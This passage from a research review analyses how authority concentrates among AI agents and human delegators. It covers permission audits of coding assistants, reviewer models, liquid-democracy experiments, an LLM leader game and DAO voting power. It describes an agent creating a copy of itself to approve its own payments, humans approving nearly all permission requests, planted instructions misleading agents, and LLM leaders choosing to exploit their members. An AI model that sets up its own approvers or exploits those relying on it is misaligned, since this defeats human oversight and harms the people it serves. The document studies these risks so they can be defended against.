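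| Gemini, Plan | 76 | 69 | 1.092 | 0.121 |
| Gemini, Plan with model review | 76 | 11 | 1.947 | 0.071 |

When the user approves requests in Codex, the assistant can bring about 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user's approval. Two are out of reach. The assistant's Principal Authority is therefore

(318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764.

The user's is (279/2)/599 = 0.233. This covers only what happens through Codex, since users can delete their own files without it.

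According to OpenAI's documentation, Full Access removes the approvals and the restrictions on where the assistant can work. It adds only two possible outcomes, so comparing what the two modes make possible would show almost no difference. But the share of listed outcomes that the assistant can bring about alone rises from 53% to 100%.

Codex can also send requests to a reviewing model instead of the user. OpenAI describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", and the assistant's score is the same in both modes. But the reviewing model scores 0.457, almost twice the score of the user it replaces, because it can also cause 134 outcomes by itself. Most only involve reading, but some change the state of running programs. A firm that uses this mode should therefore include the reviewer when it lists the agents that an attacker might try to control.

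OpenCode's Plan mode is meant for planning work and its Build mode for carrying it out. Plan mode withholds the usual means of editing files, but a single agent can bring about the same 537 outcomes in either mode, so the restriction only changes how the agent works. Gemini's Plan mode removes far more of the agent's options, which cuts the possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

Among the other Gemini modes, Default requires the user's confirmation for 473 outcomes, Auto-edit for 382 and Yolo for seven. Turning on model review doesn't make any outcome impossible, but it adds a reviewing model to nearly every one. In Default mode, this raises the average number of parties from 1.857 to 2.837.

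Average Authority Separation leaves out everything the agent can't do, so Gemini's Plan mode scores nearly the same as Yolo although it allows about a seventh as many outcomes. Yolo with model review scores higher than Default without it (1.993 against 1.857), but the second party is nearly always a model in Yolo and the user in Default. A firm that wants a person to confirm important actions should count the outcomes that require that confirmation.

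The audit weights all 599 outcomes equally, however serious they are. If a firm counted only the 279 outcomes for which Codex needs approval, the assistant's score would be 0.5 with approvals and 1 in Full Access, a much larger gap than the one between 0.764 and 1 for all 599. Firms can use their own weights, but the audit provides no evidence on which outcomes do the most damage or how often agents cause them.

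### Copies and checks

Adding an agent can have two opposite effects on who can act alone. Chen and colleagues call it authority replication when the new agent can do alone what an existing agent could already do, and authority separation when the existing agent can no longer act without the new one.

In U's firm, giving a new agent, E, the same permissions as C would be replication. C would keep its score of 0.5, E would also score 0.5, and a payment would still need only two parties. Requiring both D and E to approve each payment would be separation. A payment would then need three parties, and C's score would fall to (1 + 1/3)/3, or 0.44.

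Most of the agents that coding assistants create have the same authority as the main assistant. In Codex, each one has the same score as the main assistant, 0.764 with approvals and 1 in Full Access. OpenCode's Explore agent, which looks through code, can bring about all 537 outcomes that the main agent can. Gemini's Generalist also matches the main assistant in every mode except Plan, where it is unavailable. Two other Gemini agents are much more limited. Investigator can only read, which gives it a score of 0.115 without model review, and the agent that answers questions about the program scores zero.

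*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that an agent should generally give the agents it creates only some of its own permissions. Attenuation, the rule that a created agent can have no more authority than its creator, does not ensure this, because it allows an exact copy with the same permissions. Gemini's Investigator shows that a product can give a helper much less authority.

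Replication matters most when someone is trying to mislead the agents. Suppose an assistant creates ten copies of itself, and planted instructions have an independent 1% chance of misleading each of the 11 agents. The probability that at least one is misled is 1 − 0.99¹¹, or about 10.5%. If an action instead needs both one assistant and one reviewer, each with an independent 1% chance of being misled, the probability that both are misled is 0.01%.

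Copies can also weaken an existing check. Codex sends requests from created agents to the same reviewer as requests from the main assistant, so one user may have to judge requests from 11 agents.

A rule that counts agents may also be too easy to satisfy. Suppose the firm allowed payments whenever any two agents agreed. C could create a copy of itself and get the copy to agree. *AuthorityLens* would count two parties, because it treats each new agent as a separate party and usually counts its creation as preparation. As with the treasurer who lent a role to a clerk, the records would show two names even though both approvals came from the same source of judgement. The firm should therefore specify which kinds of party must take part, and prevent agents from creating their own approvers.

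### When a required reviewer is a weak check

A second party protects the firm only if it refuses bad requests. *AuthorityLens* counts each reviewer as one party, no matter how carefully the reviewer works.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the company also showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while a reviewing model blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

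The testers might have been more careful on their own projects, and Anthropic reported the results to explain why it had made model review the default. Even so, the experiment gives some idea of what a second reviewer adds. The testers refused only six of the dangerous commands that the model allowed. If every command had needed both approvals, and the testers had behaved the same way, the two reviewers would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. Requiring human approval as well as the model's would have added one required party but stopped only 0.6 percentage points more of the dangerous commands.

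A reviewing model may miss what the agent missed. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 models judge claims, calculations and computer code. Errors had a median correlation of 1.00 between repeated runs of one model and an average correlation of about 0.6 between open models from different families. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

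These studies did not test requests for permission, so the correlations may differ for those requests. But if the same planted instructions always misled both the assistant and its reviewer, the 0.01% risk in the earlier example would return to 1%, even though Authority Separation would still be 2.

### Delegation centrality

*AuthorityLens* measures what an agent can do, but not how many other agents depend on its work. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) proposes a measure of that dependence, delegation centrality, as part of a theory of where to concentrate review. The *topology* page of the accompanying software's documentation defines it as an agent's fan-out (the number of agents that directly receive its work) weighted by downstream depth (how far the chains continue beyond it). Correcting a high-scoring agent's mistakes improves a lot of later work.

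Azevedo's main example is a software team's workflow in which one agent writes code and another reviews it. The code then goes to three separate checks, for tests, requirements and security, before a final decision on whether to accept it. A mistake that the reviewer misses reaches all three checks at once. *Topology as Governance*, another page of the documentation, compares using a more expensive model for the review with using it to write the code. Both options raised the highest quality the workflow could reach only slightly, by 0.008 for the review and 0.0008 for writing the code, on a scale from 0 to 1.

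To decide which agent most needs attention, Azevedo multiplies delegation centrality by two other numbers:

priority = delegation centrality × masking × (1 − skill).

Masking is the quality of an agent's work after correction divided by its quality before correction. If agent C gets 62% of its work right and a reviewer raises that to 90%, masking is 0.90/0.62, or about 1.45. When masking is high, the quality of the finished work alone does not justify removing the reviewer.

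*Equation-to-Code Reference* describes the priority score as a practical heuristic, not a theorem. The evidence for it comes from simulations that share the theory's assumptions and from one reconstructed workflow of 2,400 items. The calculation also requires a graph without cycles, so a firm could not apply it directly to the many agent workflows that return work for revision.

Delegation centrality can also be low for an agent with a great deal of authority. If work in U's firm follows the delegation edges, C scores lower than A or B because only D comes after it, even though A and B both depend on C to do their jobs. D scores zero, although it sends the money. OpenCode's Explore would also score zero if no other agent used its findings, even though it can bring about 537 outcomes alone. By contrast, the price-comparison service that advises ten purchasing agents has a Principal Authority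 of zero for purchases, because it cannot buy anything, but a high delegation centrality, because one bad recommendation can affect what all ten buy.

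## Experiments on delegation with people and with language models

An audit can establish that an agent could empty the firm's account, but not whom people or agents choose to trust or how the chosen party then behaves. Researchers have studied those choices in controlled experiments. In the experiments with people, group members decided whether to hand their votes to someone better informed. In one experiment with language models, agents chose leaders who could take part of the agents' earnings.

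### How delegating to an expert can lower accuracy

Suppose five members of an association must pick the better of two suppliers. One member, the expert, is right 70% of the time. The other four are each right 60% of the time, and all five make their mistakes independently. If everyone votes, the majority is right when the expert and at least two others are right, or when the expert is wrong and at least three others are right:

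0.7 × 0.8208 + 0.3 × 0.4752 = 0.717.

If the other four delegate to the expert, the group is right only 70% of the time. Each of the four has replaced a judgement that is right 60% of the time with a better one, but the group now relies on one opinion instead of five, so the four can no longer outvote the expert's mistakes.

A little delegation does help. If one member delegates, the expert casts two of the five votes, and the group is right 72.0% of the time. If a second member delegates, the expert holds three votes and decides alone, so accuracy drops to 70%.

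*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, a 2025 review of how well voting methods find correct answers, uses a rule that explains this pattern. When voters err independently, each voter's ideal weight is proportional to the logarithm of their odds of being right. That logarithm is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 for the expert and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for each of the others, so the expert should have about twice as many votes as anyone else.

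The loss can be much larger in a big group. In the review's example, 3,000 members are each right 52.5% of the time, and an expert is right 73.1% of the time. If the members all vote, the group is right 99.7% of the time, because their many small advantages over a coin toss add up. If they all delegate to the expert, accuracy falls to 73.1%.

This argument depends on the members having independent information. In another of the review's examples, all 3,000 members copy their answer from the same source, such as the top result of a web search. Their votes then amount to one opinion that is right 52.5% of the time, and the group would do better to follow the expert. Similarly, a firm that delegates to nine similar AI models, like the panel that was worth about 2.2 independent judges, risks less accuracy by following only the best one than it would if the models were independent.

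### Two experiments with voters

Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, proved that in their model some amount of delegation always beats having everyone vote. The model assumes a finite group with known experts and at least two other members, whose accuracy can be anywhere between that of a coin toss and that of the experts. The researchers then tested whether people delegate the right amount.

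Their first experiment had 300 participants, who tried to guess which of two boxes contained a prize. Each participant received a message suggesting a box, along with the probability that the message was correct. The probability was 70% for experts. For non-experts it was between 50% and 70%, and only the recipient knew the figure. Groups had either five members with one expert or 15 members with three. In some rounds, non-experts could vote or delegate to an expert, whom the computer picked at random. In others, they could vote or abstain.

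The table gives the accuracy that each method could achieve if participants used it as well as possible.

| Group size | Everyone votes | Best use of delegation | Best use of abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71.7% | 73.1% | 72.4% |
| 15 | 83.2% | 84.3% | 84.9% |

To reach 73.1% in a group of five, non-experts should delegate only when their message is less than about 54% reliable, which happens about 21% of the time. In groups of 15, the best delegation rate is about 16%. Participants delegated 2 to 3.5 times as often as they should have, but they abstained at close to the best rate of 40%.

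In a group of five, the expert decides alone once two of the other four delegate, so delegating twice as often as is ideal has a large effect. If the four choose independently, the probability that at least two delegate is about 20% at the ideal rate and 58% at double that rate.

Letting people delegate did worse than universal voting in three of the four comparisons, while letting them abstain did at least as well in all four. None of these differences was statistically significant, partly because delegation and universal voting produced the same decision more than 70% of the time. Mooers and colleagues therefore resampled their participants to simulate the experiment 100,000 times, and compared the two methods only on decisions where they disagreed. Universal voting was right more often than delegation in 70% of the simulations with groups of five and 67% of those with groups of 15.

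Those percentages measure how consistently universal voting came out ahead, but not its margin. The two methods disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. In groups of five, the most common result was that universal voting got 54% of those decisions right and delegation 46%, so delegation lowered overall accuracy by about two percentage points.

The second experiment tested whether people would still over-delegate without being shown exact probabilities. Each of 550 online participants watched 300 moving dots for one second. Either 3% or 5% of the dots moved together to the left or right, and participants had to identify the direction. They did not know how accurate they or the others were. The groups had 5, 15 or 125 members, and the experts were the 20% of each group with the best recent scores.

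Theory gives no best delegation rate for this task, because the right choice depends on what participants believe about one another. In groups of five, participants delegated more than twice as often as they abstained, and in groups of 15 they delegated 60% more often. Universal voting produced the most correct decisions at every group size. In the simulations, it beat delegation 87% of the time for groups of five, 97% for groups of 15 and 95% for the group of 125. It beat abstention less consistently, in 58%, 69% and 48% of simulations respectively.

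People may delegate too much partly because they overestimate experts. Participants who saw the easier version of the dots thought the experts were right 71% of the time, when the true figure was 63%. This cannot fully explain the excess, because participants in the first experiment knew exactly how reliable the experts were. In groups of five, non-experts whose own message was at least 65% reliable still delegated 37% of the time, but abstained only 9% of the time.

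Mooers and colleagues suspect that people compare themselves with the expert and forget that everyone else is doing the same. Someone who had to choose between their own 65% message and the expert's 70% message would be right to take the expert's, but it is a mistake to ignore how many votes the expert already has. The researchers also considered whether participants delegated because they thought too many poorly informed people were voting. If so, participants should have delegated less after learning that many others had, but there was little sign of this.

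### Evidence in favour of delegation

In *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*, Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion. They ran six experiments with 168 participants, in groups whose members already had social ties. Participants could delegate a whole set of questions to anyone in their group. They later answered the delegated questions themselves, so the researchers could compare delegated and direct voting on the same people. *Liquid Democracy in Practice* (Revel, Halpern and colleagues, 2022), an earlier report from the same research programme, describes the tasks, which included recognising landmarks, explaining English idioms and predicting sports results.

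Less accurate participants delegated more often, and participants tended to choose more accurate delegates. Berinsky and colleagues prove that delegation is very unlikely to make a large group noticeably less accurate under two conditions. The largest number of votes held by any one person must grow more slowly than the group, and delegation must raise the average accuracy behind each vote by at least a fixed amount. They conclude that their participants' behaviour meets both conditions.

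The two research teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Mooers and colleagues point out that delegation did not significantly improve accuracy in the other team's experiments. The theorem favouring delegation applies to large groups, but in a committee of five, one extra delegation can give one person control. In the other team's experiments, participants knew one another and could spread their votes over many delegates, whereas Mooers and colleagues sent every delegated vote to a fifth of the group. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) cites theoretical work in which concentration stays limited if voters choose independently and only mildly prefer more competent delegates.

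An expert with too many votes could also use only some of them. In an example from *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, an expert holds 27,000 of 30,000 votes, and 3,000 less accurate members hold one each. By casting only ten votes, the expert raises the group's accuracy from 73.1% to 99.7%. This requires the expert to know roughly how accurate everyone is and to care more about the group being right than about winning.

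### A game in which members can leave their leader

In the voting experiments, the experts wanted the same result as the people who delegated to them. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, study leaders who can profit at their members' expense. Members can respond by leaving, and the paper asks when this threat is enough to keep a leader honest. (It calls leaders "centres" and uses "delegates" for the members who hand decisions to them.)

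In the game, each group pays a fixed cost of 1 per round, which its m members, including the leader, share equally. Everyone except the leader also loses 0.6 per round by giving up control. The leader can exploit any member, which moves 0.4 per round from that member to the leader. Groups stay fixed for periods of five rounds, and after each round the game continues with probability 0.99.

A group must have at least three members to be worth joining. An agent on its own loses 1 per round, while a member whom the leader treats fairly loses 1/m + 0.6, where m is the number of members. The member's loss is no greater than the lone agent's if m is at least 2.5.

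The group also has a maximum size, because a member's departure adds less to the leader's share of the cost as the group grows. When one member leaves, that share rises from 1/m to 1/(m − 1), an increase of 1/(m(m − 1)). The increase is 0.167 per round in a group of three but about 0.001 in a group of 30.

Suppose the leader exploits one member from the start of a period and the member then leaves for good. After allowing for the chance that the game ends early, the leader can expect to gain

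0.4 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴) = 1.96.

The higher costs begin after five rounds and last for the rest of the game, so the expected loss is

0.99⁵ × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …)/(m(m − 1)) = 95.1/(m(m − 1)).

The leader does better by treating the member fairly if this loss is at least 1.96, which requires m(m − 1) to be no more than about 48.5. Fair treatment is therefore better for the leader in a group of seven, where m(m − 1) is 42 and the loss is 2.26, but exploiting the member is better in a group of eight, where m(m − 1) is 56 and the loss is 1.70.

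Groups of three to seven are therefore both worth joining and small enough for the threat of departure to deter leaders from exploiting members. With 30 agents, this means at least five groups. The range depends heavily on the rules. If exploited members left only half the time, the maximum would fall from seven to five. If periods lasted 20 rounds instead of five, the maximum would fall to three, since leaders could exploit their members for longer before anyone could leave.

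### Ten runs with thirty agents

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran the game ten times with 30 agents, all using GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model than GPT-6 Sol. Five runs had a centralised start, with one randomly chosen agent leading the other 29. The other five had a decentralised start, with every agent independent and free to volunteer as a leader. Each run lasted 20 periods. Between periods, exploited members had to leave their leader, and other members could leave. Agents without a group could volunteer to lead, and those still without a group could join a leader or stay independent.

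The researchers counted a group as viable if it had three to seven members. At least two viable groups existed at once in 117 of the 200 periods, 55 after a centralised start and 62 after a decentralised one. But agents moved to larger groups to save costs, leaders exploited them, and the groups broke up and formed again. Some groups reached 14 members. Agents spent only about a quarter of their time in groups of viable size, and leaders of those groups could still exploit their members.

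| | Centralised start | Decentralised start |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with at least two viable groups | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Agents' time in groups of viable size | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Members' time under exploitation, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Leaders' share of the gains from forming groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |

If the leader's share of the group's gain is above 100%, the members together would have been better off alone. For example, a group of five saves 4 per round in shared costs, but its four ordinary members lose 2.4 by giving up control, which leaves a gain of 1.6. Even a fair leader receives half of this, 0.8, because the leader keeps control. If the leader exploits three members, the leader's gain rises to 2.0, which is 125% of the total, and the members together lose 0.4.

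Members came out ahead in all five runs with a decentralised start but lost out in four of the five with a centralised start. This suggests that the first distribution of authority can have lasting effects, but five pairs of runs are too few to tell how large they are.

The researchers also gave GPT-6 Sol the situations that Luna's agents had faced and asked what it would do. The two models were almost equally willing to lead, volunteering in 99.17% and 96.53% of 4,551 cases. They differed more in how they used the position. In 1,988 decisions, Sol chose to start exploiting at least one more member 41.80% of the time, compared with 31.79% for Luna. Most of the gap came from the runs with a decentralised start, where the rates were 44.33% for Sol and 28.11% for Luna. After a centralised start, they were 38.64% and 36.38%.

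Sol's answers did not affect the game, so the comparison does not show how a population of Sol agents would develop. Its members might leave more often, or its leaders might learn to hold back.

### Why leaving did not keep leaders honest

Leaders exploited members even in groups of three to seven, where the calculation favours honesty. Luna began new exploitation in 20.76% of decisions in these groups, and Sol did so in 31.46%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues attribute this to replacement. The calculation assumes that a member who leaves is permanently lost, but in the simulations new members could join immediately and former members could later return.

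Replacing a lost member removes most of the penalty. If a leader of seven finds a replacement one period later, the expected loss falls from 2.26 to about 0.11, far below the gain of 1.96. Even in a group of three, it is only 0.78. If the replacement arrives immediately, the leader loses nothing.

The models' written explanations are consistent with this account. The researchers used a statistical method to sort the explanations into four themes. In the 440 decisions where Sol chose to exploit and Luna did not, Luna's explanations mostly concerned the future cost of losing members (67.3% of the weight, against 3.3% for Sol). Sol's explanations mostly concerned turnover and the chance of keeping the group's size (64.5%, against 15.0% for Luna). The researchers acknowledge that a model's explanation may not describe what caused its choice. If these explanations do, Sol may have exploited more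 because it understood the game better, not because it cared less about the members.

New members kept joining partly because they could not know how a leader had treated others. Agents could see each group's size, but only the leader and the victims knew about exploitation, and victims could not warn anyone. A public record of each leader's conduct might have made departures more damaging to the leader. The experiment did not test this or other remedies, such as audits, fines or members leaving together.

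In other respects, the game made it easy for members to hold leaders to account. Members always detected exploitation, and the rules then forced them to leave. In a real firm, U may not notice that C is overcharging and may have no convenient alternative, so U's threat to leave could be weaker still. But U could sue C's operator or demand a refund, which no agent in the game could do.

The experiment is evidence that when agents pursue their own gain, having several leaders to choose from does not reliably protect the people who delegate to them. It provides little evidence about how often AI agents exploit people who rely on them, because all the agents were instructed to maximise their own total payoff, and the instructions described exploitation neutrally, as an "alternative treatment" that the rules allowed. An agent instructed to serve its members might behave quite differently.

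### Many leaders, one model

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues distinguish the number of independent centres from the diversity of their behaviour. Thirty agents might divide into six groups of five, so that no leader controls more than a sixth of them. But if all six leaders run on the same model, they may exploit their members in the same circumstances. A member who left one leader would then get similar treatment from the next.

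This limits what a firm can achieve by spreading its work. If U dislikes how C handles suppliers and switches to a competitor's agent built on the same model, the new agent may follow the same pattern of decisions.

The experiment supports only part of this argument. It shows that Luna and Sol often choose differently in the same situation, agreeing on whether to exploit in only 65.74% of cases. It did not measure whether leaders running on the same model act alike, which would require comparing several leaders' decisions in the same situation.

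### Concentration without a choice of leader

Work can also become concentrated when agents never choose a leader. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* analysed more than 1.5 million interactions on coding, planning and other tasks to see how agents divide reasoning effort. The agents within each experiment had the same model, instructions and tools, but in large groups the most active tenth of those that took part did about 34% of the work, compared with an equal share of 10%.

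The study traces this to how agents choose what to work on. They tend to build on, divide up or dispute claims that have already attracted attention, so a claim with an early lead attracts still more work. Its early contributors remain central, even if they are no more capable than other agents.

This concentration can accompany worse results. As groups grew, agents created new lines of work faster than they combined existing ones. Among the runs with the most intense activity, 68% failed, and the failed runs had more contradictions and combined less work than the successful ones. Prompting agents to combine their work when new lines outpaced combination by too much improved their success rate. This is stronger evidence of a causal link than the correlation alone.

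If D pays whichever supplier the group's discussion favours, the agents that do most of the reasoning can have real authority over the payment, even though doing that reasoning does not give them permission to act. The price-comparison service had the same kind of authority over the ten purchasing agents.

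## Concentration observed in liquid democracy platforms and token-based organisations

Several organisations have for years let people delegate their votes on systems that recorded every delegation. The records show how concentrated voting power became in real decisions, and in one case how the most powerful delegates used that power.

### The German Pirate Party

Germany's Pirate Party used LiquidFeedback to survey its members' opinions and develop its programme. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed daily copies of the party's database from August 2010 to November 2013. In that time, the platform's 13,836 users made 14,964 delegations and cast 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals. Users could delegate their votes on all issues, in one subject area or on a single issue, and other members could see how each account voted.

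Every member started with one vote, so any large difference in voting weight came from delegation. Most voters received no delegations, but 38 had more than 100. Received delegations became more unequally distributed over the period, as measured by the Gini coefficient. Mutual delegation became rarer, and more delegations went to popular members who did not delegate back.

Shared opinions explain little of this popularity. Before one member delegated to another, the two had agreed on 61% of the proposals they both voted on, compared with 51% for a random pair. But delegates were more active than most voters. The median delegate had voted 64 times, compared with 42 for members who had delegated to someone and 8 for voters overall.

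Kling and colleagues distinguish a delegate's potential power, the ability to decide the outcome of a vote, from exercised power, which counts only the outcomes the delegate reversed. Suppose a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast, one delegate holds 30 votes, and everyone else casts 60 votes in favour and 40 against. Without the delegate, the proposal would fail. If the delegate votes yes, it passes with 90 of 130 votes, so the delegate has exercised power. If the delegate votes no, it still fails, so the delegate has only potential power.

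Potential power grew roughly in line with voting weight, but exercised power grew much more slowly. On average, powerful delegates reversed the result in about a third of the votes they could have decided. Removing all delegated votes would have left 84.9% of results unchanged. This assumes that members who delegated would otherwise not have voted, though some might have.

Kling and colleagues conclude that the most powerful delegates acted responsibly and stabilised the system. Members approved fewer proposals as they gained experience, and the approval rate in direct votes fell from about 80% to below 50%. With votes cast by delegates included, approval settled at about 70%, just above the two-thirds that proposals usually needed. But delegates therefore helped to pass proposals that experienced members voting directly might have rejected. The researchers suspect that delegates felt social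 pressure not to defeat a proposal single-handedly, but they did not test this.

Concentrated voting power is not safe just because the delegates who hold it have used it with restraint. Kling and colleagues themselves see no reason to assume that the restraint will last, and *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) points out that a balanced distribution of power could still be desirable.

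In the party's records, large delegates could decide a vote more often than the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices predicted. Both indices assume that yes and no are equally likely, but the average member approved 71% of proposals, so many results fell close to the two-thirds line, where a large delegate is most likely to decide the outcome. An index that included this shared tendency to approve had a squared error of 0.63, compared with 0.90 for Shapley-Shubik and 1.32 for Banzhaf. A platform with records of past votes can therefore improve on the standard indices.

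### Google's internal system

Google employees used delegation much less. *Google Votes* (Hardt and Lopes, 2015) reports that about 15,000 employees cast 87,000 votes on an internal system between March 2012 and February 2015. Only 3.6% of the votes were delegated, and 355 delegations existed at the end. More than two-thirds of the votes came from a single food fair, where employees chose snacks for the company's kitchens. One vegan employee advertised for support and received 14 delegations.

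The report shows that people may rarely delegate even when the software encourages them to. After each vote, Google's system prompted employees to increase their voting power by advertising for delegations. The report contains no measure of concentration.

### Registration, staking and delegation in DAOs

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) manages software and money through rules written into programs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. Its members vote with tokens, usually one vote per token (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, *Slaying the Dragon*, 2025).

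Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 active DAOs with some of the largest treasuries on the Ethereum blockchain. In 39 of them, the ten largest token holders had more than half of the voting power. The researchers traced part of this concentration to three mechanisms that DAOs introduced for security or to increase participation.

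Some DAOs require holders to register their tokens before they can vote, which helps to stop a DAO's own treasury from voting. In the 36 DAOs that require this, holders had registered an average of only 21% of eligible tokens. At that rate, somebody who registered 11% of eligible tokens would hold a majority of the votes. Exchanges hold many of the unregistered tokens for customers who cannot easily vote, but letting exchanges vote could concentrate power further. The exchange Binance is the largest holder in Lido, a DAO without registration, and Pahari and colleagues say that Binance could guarantee the result of Lido's votes.

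Staking requires voters to lock up their tokens for a time, so that an attacker cannot buy tokens, pass a harmful proposal and immediately sell them. None of the DAOs in the study that use staking had suffered such an attack. But in some, a holder has to lock tokens for up to four years to get the most votes and the largest share of profits. Intermediaries lock the tokens instead and give the holder a substitute that can be sold at any time. The intermediary keeps the votes, while most of the profits go to the holder. One intermediary, Convex, controls 53% of the voting power in Curve and 46% in Frax. Two others control 57% of the voting power in Angle and 65% in Balancer.

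This arrangement affects votes much as delegation does, except that holders cannot revoke it. Holders who dislike how Convex votes cannot exchange the substitute for their original tokens. They can only sell it, often at a large discount.

Ordinary delegation had a smaller and less consistent effect. In about a fifth of the DAOs, the ten largest delegates' combined share of the votes was more than five percentage points higher than that of the ten largest direct voters. The gap was widest in Gitcoin, at 19.5 points. In about 40% of the DAOs with delegation, the difference was negligible. Delegation was associated with less concentration only in 0x Protocol, where one account can divide its votes among several delegates.

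Delegates in these DAOs cannot pass on votes they receive from others, so the figures provide no evidence about long delegation chains.

### Holdings, delegation and inactivity

Voting power can become concentrated because a few accounts own most of the tokens, because many members choose the same delegate, or because most members neither vote nor delegate. Limits on delegation would address only the second cause, so it matters how much each contributes.

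*Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) studied five DAOs using records up to June 2025. The Gini coefficient for voting power was above 0.94 in all five. One delegate held more than half of the delegated power in ENS, which manages names for blockchain accounts. It took 13 delegates to reach the same share in Compound, a lending service, and 16 in Uniswap, an exchange.

Most of this inequality existed before anyone delegated. The Gini coefficient for token holdings was already above 0.99 in four of the five organisations. Many holders also delegate to themselves, which makes their tokens count as votes without giving anyone else power. The table gives the share of delegations that holders made to themselves.

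| DAO | Gini coefficient of holdings | Delegations to oneself | Most accounts delegating to one delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aave | above 0.99 | 77% | 357 |
| Compound | above 0.99 | 83% | 344 |
| ENS | above 0.99 | 29% | 6,614 |
| Nouns | 0.75 | 64% | 18 |
| Uniswap | above 0.99 | 92% | 454 |

Messias and Ide conclude that delegation amplifies the inequality. Their figures support this better for Compound than for Uniswap. In Compound, 19 accounts held a majority of the tokens, but only 13 delegates held a majority of the delegated votes. In Uniswap, at most eight accounts held a majority of the tokens, and 16 delegates held a majority of the delegated votes. The two counts cover different tokens, though, because the first includes tokens held by treasuries and exchanges, which do not normally vote. Pahari and colleagues estimate that Uniswap's treasury alone holds 37% of its tokens.

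A delegate with many votes may also be unable to pass a proposal. ENS's documentation describes a delegation of 3.8 million tokens to a program that can only vote against proposals, to protect the treasury from attacks. This program could be the dominant delegate in the 2025 data, although the study does not confirm this.

In June 2026 ENS co-founder Nick Johnson delegated his own tokens to himself and used them to block the renewal of the Security Council, which could cancel malicious proposals. According to The Defiant's *ENS co founder proposes delegating 5M ENS tokens to reform DAO governance*, Johnson controlled an estimated 3.26 million tokens, about half of all those delegated. A limit on how many votes a delegate could receive from other people would not have affected him, because his voting power came from his own holdings.

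Such holdings carry more weight when other holders don't vote. In a 2026 ENS election, 60 people voted with 1.44 million tokens between them, according to *Meta-Governance Working Group Steward Nominations Term 7 (2026)*. That is about 1.4% of all ENS tokens and less than half of Johnson's holding. Among the 100 DAOs that Sharma and colleagues studied, those with wider participation had less concentrated power. The causation could run either way, since small holders may not vote because they expect a few large accounts to decide.

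Some members also leave old delegations in place without checking them. Members of the Internet Computer, a blockchain network, must vote, choose whom to follow or confirm an existing choice every six months to keep their voting power. Members discussing the change in *Periodic confirmation of following is released!* put the resulting fall in total voting power at about 10%, which suggests that a substantial minority of votes belonged to people who had stopped paying attention. But removing inactive votes increases everyone else's share, so after a 10% fall, an active member with 45% of the votes would hold half.

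*Unveiling the Impact of Delegated Voting on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* provides the evidence closest to a causal test of delegation, by comparing DAOs that adopted it with those that did not. It finds that delegation increased participation and improved decisions, but in the long term also concentrated voting power and reduced engagement among both new and active voters. DAOs choose whether to adopt delegation, so those that did may have differed in other ways, such as already having trouble attracting voters. The comparison is still better evidence than a single snapshot, which cannot separate the effect of delegation from inequality that already existed.

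Delegation can also be meant to spread power. The Web3 Foundation, which supports the Polkadot blockchain, lent the voting power of 42 million of its tokens to six community groups. Its review, *Reflections on the DV Program So Far & What's Next!?*, found that 18.9% of results would have been different without the groups' votes. However, some people had joined several groups and so could influence more than one group's votes.

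### Lists that put the most powerful first

Many token holders choose a delegate on Tally, a website that can sort delegates by voting power, by number of delegators or at random. Messias and Ide argue that sorting by voting power helps delegates who already have a lot of it, because people tend to choose from the top of a list.

A small initial lead could then grow quickly. Suppose two equally good delegates have 51 and 49 votes, and 100 new members each delegate one vote. If 70% choose whoever is at the top of the list, the totals become 121 and 79, and the lead grows from two votes to 42. If each new member saw the list in random order, both delegates would gain about 50 votes and the lead would stay at about two.

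Messias and Ide did not test this effect on Tally. They cite research on how the placement of products on Amazon affects sales, and their data show that a few delegates attract much of the support. The same pattern would appear if members chose well-known delegates for their experience or because friends recommended them. Either explanation fits the rising inequality in the Pirate Party equally well. A platform could settle the question by showing delegates in different orders to randomly chosen members and comparing whom they pick. This would also test whether hiding delegates' popularity helps.

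### How far the findings apply to AI agents

Researchers could calculate these figures because the platforms kept complete records. When agents belong to several companies and nobody has the whole delegation graph, an agent as dominant as Convex could go unnoticed.

Even complete records identify accounts but not their owners. In *Recent ENS relevant token holder changes*, ENS members describe 13 accounts that had recently acquired about 2.4 million tokens. Eleven appeared to be connected, and the transfers looked like one organisation rearranging how it stored its tokens. Counting them as 13 separate holders would have underestimated the concentration. The problem could be worse with AI agents, since one company can run thousands of them under different names.

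The Gini coefficients do not apply to copied permissions, which have no fixed total to divide, but the tendency for many parties to choose the same delegate may carry over. Members of these platforms freely chose their own delegates, and many still chose the same few people. Agents might converge even more if their developers build in the same default delegate.

Agents can also delegate much faster than people. The Pirate Party's members made about 12 delegations a day, so a monthly check would have caught most changes before they had much effect. Software agents could make that many in a second, so a firm would need to check for concentration whenever an agent adds a grant, or at least before the recipient uses it for anything important.

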